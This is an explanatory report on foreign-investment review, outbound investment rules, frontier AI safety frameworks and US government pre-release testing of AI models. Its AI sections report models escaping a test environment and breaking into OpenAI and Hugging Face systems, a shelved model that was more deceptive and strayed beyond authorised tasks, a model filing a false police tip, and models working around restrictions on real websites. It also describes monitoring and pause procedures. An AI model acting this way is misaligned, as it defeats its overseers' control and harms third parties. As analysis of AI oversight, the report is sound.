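The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and some smaller stakes, for threats to national security. The Treasury Department chairs it, and eight other departments and offices, including Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, have a vote. In practice the committee works by consensus, and when members disagree, they pass the case to more senior officials.

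Most companies file with CFIUS voluntarily, so that the government won't challenge the deal later. Filing is compulsory for some investments in companies that make "critical technologies", a category that includes many items on export control lists. The usual test is whether the company would need a licence to export its technology to the investor. Most licence exceptions don't count, so an investor may have to file even if it could receive the company's products without an individual licence.

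The export control list also affects which foreign investments must be filed with CFIUS. A foreign company that buys an American maker of listed quantum computers will often have to file. A foreign buyer of an AI developer may not have to file on this ground, because no public control-list threshold now covers finished models, but CFIUS can still choose to review the purchase.

A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. In extraordinary circumstances the committee can extend the investigation by 15 days. If it sends the case to the President, the President has 15 days to decide, which brings the maximum to 120 days. Companies often withdraw and refile when they need more time, which restarts the review period.

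CFIUS can clear a deal or negotiate conditions, such as barring the foreign owner from certain research. It can also suspend a deal during the review, but only the President can block one permanently. In February 2025, President Trump told the committee to stop relying on open-ended conditions and prefer specific steps companies could finish by a set date. That year the Treasury also began work on a faster route for trusted investors, mainly from allied countries.

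A deal that closed without clearance always carries some risk of being reversed. In April 2024 HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought a chip business from the American company Emcore for about $3 million. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the business within 180 days. The low price shows that a deal's value is a poor guide to its sensitivity.

### The UK National Security and Investment Act

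In Britain, a single minister, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, decides with advice from a unit in the Cabinet Office. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors. The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

AI and quantum technologies are both on the list of sectors, but the quantum definition is wider. The AI sector covers companies that develop AI for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. The quantum sector includes computing, communications, sensing, and encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Neither definition sets a minimum number of qubits or amount of training compute, so even a very small company can be covered. In July 2025 the government consulted on new definitions for several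 sectors, including AI, and proposed exempting some internal reorganisations.

The government has 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for a full assessment. The assessment can take another 30 working days, plus 45 more if the case is difficult, for a total of 105, or about five months. The buyer can agree to a further extension. The minister can also call in deals outside the 17 sectors, normally for up to five years after they close.

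The first outright block under the Act concerned AI hardware. The University of Manchester had agreed to license a vision technology called SCAMP to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. SCAMP chips have a small processor beside each light sensor, so a camera can interpret an image without sending it to a separate computer. Researchers have run small neural networks on them. In July 2022 the government blocked the licence because the technology could help build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten British security.

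No company was for sale in this case, but the Act also covers purchases and licences of assets, including intellectual property. Notification is compulsory only for stakes in companies. A university that licenses its research abroad may therefore need to consider investment law as well as export law, even if it would not call the agreement an investment.

The government has also undone a completed purchase. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, took full control of Britain's Newport Wafer Fab in July 2021. In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of it. The American company Vishay took over the factory in 2024, two and a half years after Nexperia's purchase.

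### American money in Chinese technology

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It controls some American investment in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, AI or quantum technology. Officials were concerned about the expertise and business contacts that come with an investor's money. The rule generally exempts purchases of publicly traded shares.

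The Treasury does not review these deals in advance. American investors have to work out for themselves whether the rule forbids a deal, requires them to report it within 30 days after it closes, or doesn't apply.

| Chinese company's work | Forbidden | Must report |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by training compute | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>24</sup> if the data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations |
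| AI, by purpose | Systems designed only, or intended, for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Other systems designed for government or military use, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots |
| Quantum | Developing a quantum computer or producing its critical components, certain sensors for military or intelligence use, and certain quantum networks | No separate category |

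The reporting threshold is low. Training a model with 7 billion active parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10<sup>23</sup> operations (6 × 7 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>), and many ordinary models are much larger. The low threshold does little harm because the investor only has to file a report.

The quantum category has no minimum number of qubits, so an American fund is not allowed to finance a Chinese start-up developing a 10-qubit computer, even though entry 4A906 would not cover the machine. The stricter rule makes sense, because an investment supports everything the company builds later, while an export usually transfers one machine. But it also means American investors can't use the export list to check whether a quantum investment is legal.

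In December 2025 Congress put the outbound controls into a statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. It extends them to hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and to more countries, including Russia and Iran. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations. The existing rule applies until the new ones take effect.

### What has to wait

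These systems differ most in what companies may do before officials decide.

| System | Before a decision | If the company goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| US export licence | The export must wait | Fines, and prison for deliberate violations |
| CFIUS, compulsory filing | The parties must file at least 30 days before closing | A fine of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater |
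| CFIUS, voluntary filing | The deal can close unless the committee suspends it | The President can order a sale |
| UK, compulsory notification | The deal must wait | The deal is legally void, and closing it is a crime |
| UK, other deals | The deal can close unless an interim order prevents it | The minister can order the parties to undo it |
| US outbound, forbidden deal | There is no review, and the deal may not happen | Fines and a possible forced sale |
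| US outbound, reportable deal | The deal can close | A fine if the investor fails to report it |

If a British deal is void, the buyer never legally acquired the shares, and any votes it cast or dividends it received can be disputed. The government can validate the deal afterwards if it finds no threat. In a forced sale, the buyer did own the business and has to sell it by a deadline, probably at a poor price.

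A forced sale recovers physical assets better than it recovers knowledge. A buyer can give up a clean room or a quantum refrigerator, but its engineers will remember how a chip works, and it may have kept copies of an AI model's weights. An interim order can prevent this by stopping the transfer of designs and staff access while officials investigate. For AI and quantum companies, such an order early in the review may protect more than a forced sale two years later.

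### Several departments, but little outside scrutiny

Interagency review brings in knowledge that no single department has and keeps any one department from dominating. In 2021 members of Congress proposed a change that Kim thought would let any one agency's view prevail in licensing disputes. Kim opposed it, arguing that most of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations and that the chair overruled Defense only when Defense's case lacked facts or a legal basis. Kim was defending Kim's own decisions, which outsiders can't check because the records are closed. But the argument against a veto is still good, because a veto would let a department block an export without persuading anyone else.

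A department that misses its deadline loses its say in the decision, but BIS faces no consequence for holding an application for a year. The 90-day limit comes from the executive order and the regulation, although BIS and CSIS both call it statutory. The Act, in the text published by GovInfo, states only a "sense of Congress" that licensing should follow the order's procedures and generally take 30 days. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* describes a bill that would direct BIS to decide within 90 days and would order an audit of its reviews.

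Exporters have little chance of challenging delays in court. The Act, available on GovInfo, exempts export control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies, and the 1995 order states that it creates no right to judicial review. A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution, but such cases are slow and hard to win.

Courts have somewhat more influence over investment reviews. US law bars judges from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal. But in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company forced to give up American wind farms, should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. British companies can ask a court to review the minister's decision. In 2024 the High Court upheld the forced sale of a broadband company after examining the government's reasoning, some of it in secret.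 Judges in both countries are reluctant to second-guess officials on security, so these rights improve the procedure more than they change the result.

Some secrecy is unavoidable because a full explanation could reveal what intelligence agencies know about a buyer. But publishing the number of overdue applications, how long they have waited and how often the committees meet would reveal very little. CSIS recommends regularly publishing overall processing times, and suggests that an oversight body use a live dashboard or a quarterly report to check whether BIS meets its deadlines. Moving overdue applications automatically to the next committee would also help. This would force someone to decide, whereas automatic approval would be dangerous for sensitive technology and automatic refusal would reward delay.

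## How AI developers escalate and stop their own work

Licensing committees and investment reviewers usually see an AI model only when someone wants to export it or buy its developer. By then the developer has decided whether to continue training the model, let staff use it and sell access to it. Most leading developers publish the rules they follow for these decisions, usually called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists eight with conditions for halting development, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Anthropic has since weakened its conditions.

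### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

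A test result leads to a decision in four steps.

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compare the scores with levels they set beforehand. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for a deeper study, such as an attempt by human experts to misuse the model.
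3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff report on how it could cause harm and how well the safeguards work. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.
4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, a committee of the board oversees it, and the board can reverse it.

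The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet specified them in 2025, and the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend a stop, and the executives who decide are also responsible for sales. The group also depends on the staff who supply its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

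### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses one if it could help people with basic scientific training make known types, and the other if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. A model crosses the fourth, on automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

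Anthropic's experts assess these dangers in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The two officers must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors already create similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

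At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. These rules make it harder for executives to hide a bad result. But Anthropic issues the reports on a schedule rather than with each release, and it has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The policy has no general requirement that Anthropic tell the government before continuing.

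Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company also applies some safeguards before a model reaches these levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind releases a model broadly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

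It is less clear who at Google can stop a model. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a rule that "appropriate" bodies review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, and gives three Google councils as examples. The April 2026 revision of Google's framework added a governance section, but the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it thin and criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement.

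### The Astra pause

OpenAI had to apply its framework in the summer of 2026. In July, its models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. A few weeks later, tests raised the possibility that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold.

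| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before restarting it |
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and paused internal work with Astra that lacked stronger security |
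| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI acted before it was certain that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared the day after the company concluded that it could not rule that level out. Acting on that uncertainty is sensible, since tests can miss abilities that an attacker would find.

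The pause was narrower than the framework's wording suggests. OpenAI stopped work that lacked the new controls but continued smaller-scale training under them. It could argue that these controls were the safeguards it had to specify, but the framework contains no Critical standard that outsiders could check them against. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. A rewrite was under way on 18 August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Astra went on sale 16 days later, and at the end of September OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

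There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra broke in far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also built a complete attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page file.

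The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten different tricks would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). OpenAI therefore also relied on separate filters and account monitoring, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions.

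OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the July break-in. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, so the result may not predict how Astra behaves in unfamiliar situations.

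### Thirty minutes to decide

The pause also produced a clearer rule for stopping dangerous work during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how an alarm now moves through the company:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token.
2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful AI systems examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
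3. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step is the most important because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Without this rule, an unsure team will often let an expensive run continue while it investigates. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to reduce it.

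By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Its monitors could also stop a training job automatically if the model reached the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with tools, because the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

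OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and proposed requiring written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Runs would then need permission to continue, although that permission would still come from inside the company.

### Two models held back

Reuters reported the same day, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

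The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception alone. However, the safeguards on a model with dangerous cyber abilities have to work even if the model misbehaves, so poor alignment can be a reason to withhold it. Shelving GPT-6.1 is better evidence of effective internal review than the Astra pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned product instead of releasing it a few weeks late. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says stricter requirements are now slowing the company's releases.

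In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected customers but not to the general public, mainly because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks, so the company seems to have made this decision outside its threshold system. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but a company can more easily reverse a decision that no written rule required.

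Keeping the model from the public protected against outside attackers, but not against mistakes or sabotage by the model inside the company. In its risk report, Anthropic said that its own staff used the model heavily for programming and generating data, and that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

### The false police tip

A fast stop procedure doesn't help until someone notices the problem. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

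Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

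Capability thresholds would not have helped here, because a small model can send a false tip as easily as a powerful one. A rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit would not have helped either, because it applies only after a monitor raises an alarm, and the two months passed before Anthropic had anything to escalate.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector that now watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A model that already had permission to use the internet might not trigger the detector, so suspending access was a cruder but safer response. OpenAI, which had similar problems, disclosed six more safety incidents in September and introduced a new process for reporting them internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety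 incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

### When an incident becomes a government matter

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. It applies to developers that build large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

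A developer covered by both laws that discovers a reportable incident at noon on 1 February 2027 would have until noon on 4 February to report it to New York and until 16 February to report it to California. New York's deadline will probably determine how quickly companies investigate.

Most of the incidents described above may not have been reportable. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk generally means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The police tip does not come close to meeting either criterion. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify, because California also counts some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially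 higher risk of catastrophe.

These deadlines also start only once the developer knows about the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can take two months to find a problem and still report it on time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's guide to its legal duties, sets no faster deadline. OpenAI's staff assess how serious an incident is, investigate it and then check whether the law requires a report. Reporting doesn't oblige the company to stop work either, although the state may ask questions that an internal committee would not.

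### Quantum computing companies

No quantum computing company has a well-known comparable framework that requires it to stop developing a machine or renting it to customers once the machine reaches a measured level of performance. The closest well-known case is Google's decision to withhold its code-breaking circuits, which concerned a single publication.

Quantum companies have had less reason to write such rules because their machines are still too small to break codes. A useful rule would be simpler than those for AI. For example, a company could promise to screen every customer before renting out a machine with 500 reliable logical qubits, less than half the number Google's attack needs. IBM's target for 2029 is well short of 500, so there is still time to agree on a threshold before it affects anyone's sales.

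### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, describes this promise and the rewrite of 24 February 2026 that replaced it. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

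Anthropic's reason for the change is that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Holden Karnofsky defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the announcement. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

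In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and that the organisers cited the February decision. Another objection to the February change is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a developer at a disadvantage, which is likely to be when competitors are close behind. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before anything had forced it to choose.

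Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross its automated research threshold. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one competitor without strong safeguards is close behind. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but its executives alone would make that decision.

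A related escape clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The conditions rule out a hasty reaction, but remaining more protective is a low standard if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

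### Stopping while competitors continue

A calculation with invented numbers shows what Anthropic's argument depends on. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent (1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>). If one stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 7.8 percent (1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup>).

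One developer's stopping would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from each of the other four above about 2.5 percent. If the developer that stopped had been safer than the rest, with a risk of 1 percent, an increase to about 2.25 percent would be enough. A careful company might have that much influence through its research and lobbying, but nobody has measured it. By the same calculation, most of the risk would remain after a single company stopped, so stopping would probably not help much.

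The argument also applies better to some dangers than to others. The break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests, so pausing those tests removed that source of danger no matter what its competitors did. The same is true of Anthropic's suspension of internet access. If the danger is that customers will use a model to build weapons or break into computers, withholding it helps much less once a competitor sells something similar. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and by early September OpenAI had broadly released a model with Critical cyber abilities, although it limited the most advanced functions. A restricted release can still give defenders a few valuable months to repair their systems.

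The Astra case suggests that developers can tolerate short pauses. OpenAI released the model 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable broad release so far. A year-long stop would be a much harder test, and none of these companies has tried one.

Longer stops would be easier if companies could verify that their competitors had stopped too. Anthropic's remaining promises depend on strong evidence about other developers' models and safeguards, which companies normally keep secret. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. Anthropic had already given six METR employees similar access. The assessors have no power to stop either company, and the companies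 can restrict some of what the assessors publish. But METR now works inside both, so it could eventually confirm to each that the other was keeping a promise to pause.

OpenAI has also promised to argue for international agreement on when development should slow or stop, even if this delays its own models. Such an agreement would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, but only if it covered the companies least willing to join and someone could enforce it.

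## Government testing before an AI model is released

The assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic can report a danger but cannot stop a release. The US government also examines new models before their public release. A small testing centre has done this since 2024 under voluntary agreements, and a June 2026 order added a second process led by the National Security Agency (NSA). Neither process gives officials formal power to block a model, but OpenAI delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6 by 13 days that summer because the government asked it to.

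### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI kept testing models, though many people had expected it to drop safety work and concentrate on speeding up AI.

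OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The agreements let officials evaluate a model before and after its release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements' stated purpose is to share information and encourage voluntary improvements, so a bad result does not oblige a developer to do anything.

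Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model trained to refuse requests for attack code will fail a hacking test even if it can write the code, and someone who stole the weights or got around the refusals could use that ability. These tests therefore measure how dangerous the model could be without its safeguards, and evaluators need separate tests of how well the safeguards work in the finished product.

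The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret information, for example about weaknesses in government systems. Staff from other departments can take part, and they give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts that CAISI convenes from across the government.

CAISI is a weak institution for such a large job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Anthropic's model used roughly $100,000 of computing to find its attack on the HAWK signature scheme. CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 100 such runs, with nothing left for staff, although developers may well supply some of the computing free.

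The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, held the post for four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test reports. The government has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

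Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had become involved in the centre's work and that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think a closer connection to the President could bring the centre more money and attention. Publishing the test results would make softened findings much easier to detect, because outsiders could compare them with what other testers found.

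### The steps in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with defending computer systems. For example, it creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. Section 3 covers new models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a voluntary process with these steps:

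1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop classified tests of advanced cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They can share their assessments with developers and researchers.
2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.
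3. **Government access.** The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Officials must protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who else gets early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

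The last step is meant to let defenders, such as banks and power companies, find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have the same model. The order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. These smaller organizations will need help as well as access, since a small hospital may have nobody who can act on a list of 200 flaws.

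The order's 30-day period comes before a developer gives trusted partners access to a model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. If a developer hands over a model to the government on 1 March 2027, it can plan to give trusted partners access by 31 March. The public release comes later. The order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves, so a company could keep to the 30-day limit and still wait months to sell its product.

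The order does not specify what happens if officials find a serious danger. It also states that it is not intended to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government in court, so a developer has no claim under the order if officials keep its model for 45 days instead of 30.

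The order gives CAISI no named role. The three lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as industry's main point of contact, but puts it in charge of unclassified evaluations. A developer may therefore go through CAISI's tests and find that the decision that matters depends on a secret NSA test.

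### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June 2026, and had shown the government the model's abilities and its launch plans. Two weeks before the planned launch, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline. On launch day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the "bad news" that, at the government's request, the company would start with a preview for a small group of partners.

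Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that group. OpenAI described the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials only received a list. But Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information repeated in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) also describes the customers as approved by the administration. If the government did approve each customer, officials could refuse any of them, which would give them more control than the joint selection described in the order.

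OpenAI complied but said publicly that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It called the preview a temporary step towards broader availability within weeks. The White House responded that it was continuing to work with AI developers on the challenges of scaling the technology.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on 9 July. The 13-day delay probably did OpenAI little commercial harm, and it gave the chosen partners some time to use the model on their own systems.

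How the government made the decision is more troubling than the delay. The agencies still had more than a month to design the framework, so OpenAI had no finished procedure to follow. It is not publicly clear what officials tested, which risk they were trying to reduce, or what changed between 26 June and 8 July. Without that information, other developers can learn little from the case about how to prepare a model for review, except to talk to the government early. Google did so in July, giving officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

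### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August. An official said it was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

On 4 August, officials discussed the AI model evaluation framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found it unclear whether the framework was finished. Two days later, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to it.

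What outsiders know about the contents comes mostly from anonymous sources and press reports, which Nolan collected:

- **Models covered:** closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
- **Timing:** developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, for a review of up to 30 days.
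- **Reviewers:** officials from several parts of the administration, with no single agency in charge.
- **Security:** the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees have limited access during the review.

The limit on employees could matter a great deal, because a model can do harm before its public release, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, and most proposals for regulating AI have concentrated on release. But if developers submit only models that are nearly ready to launch, staff may already have used them for months. The limit would then protect the review but would not make the riskiest part of development much safer.

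It is also unclear how this version fits with the order, which bases designation on cyber abilities alone. "National security risks" could include biological weapons or espionage. Officials may have widened the scope, or the sources may have described it loosely, and developers who were not involved in the discussions cannot check which.

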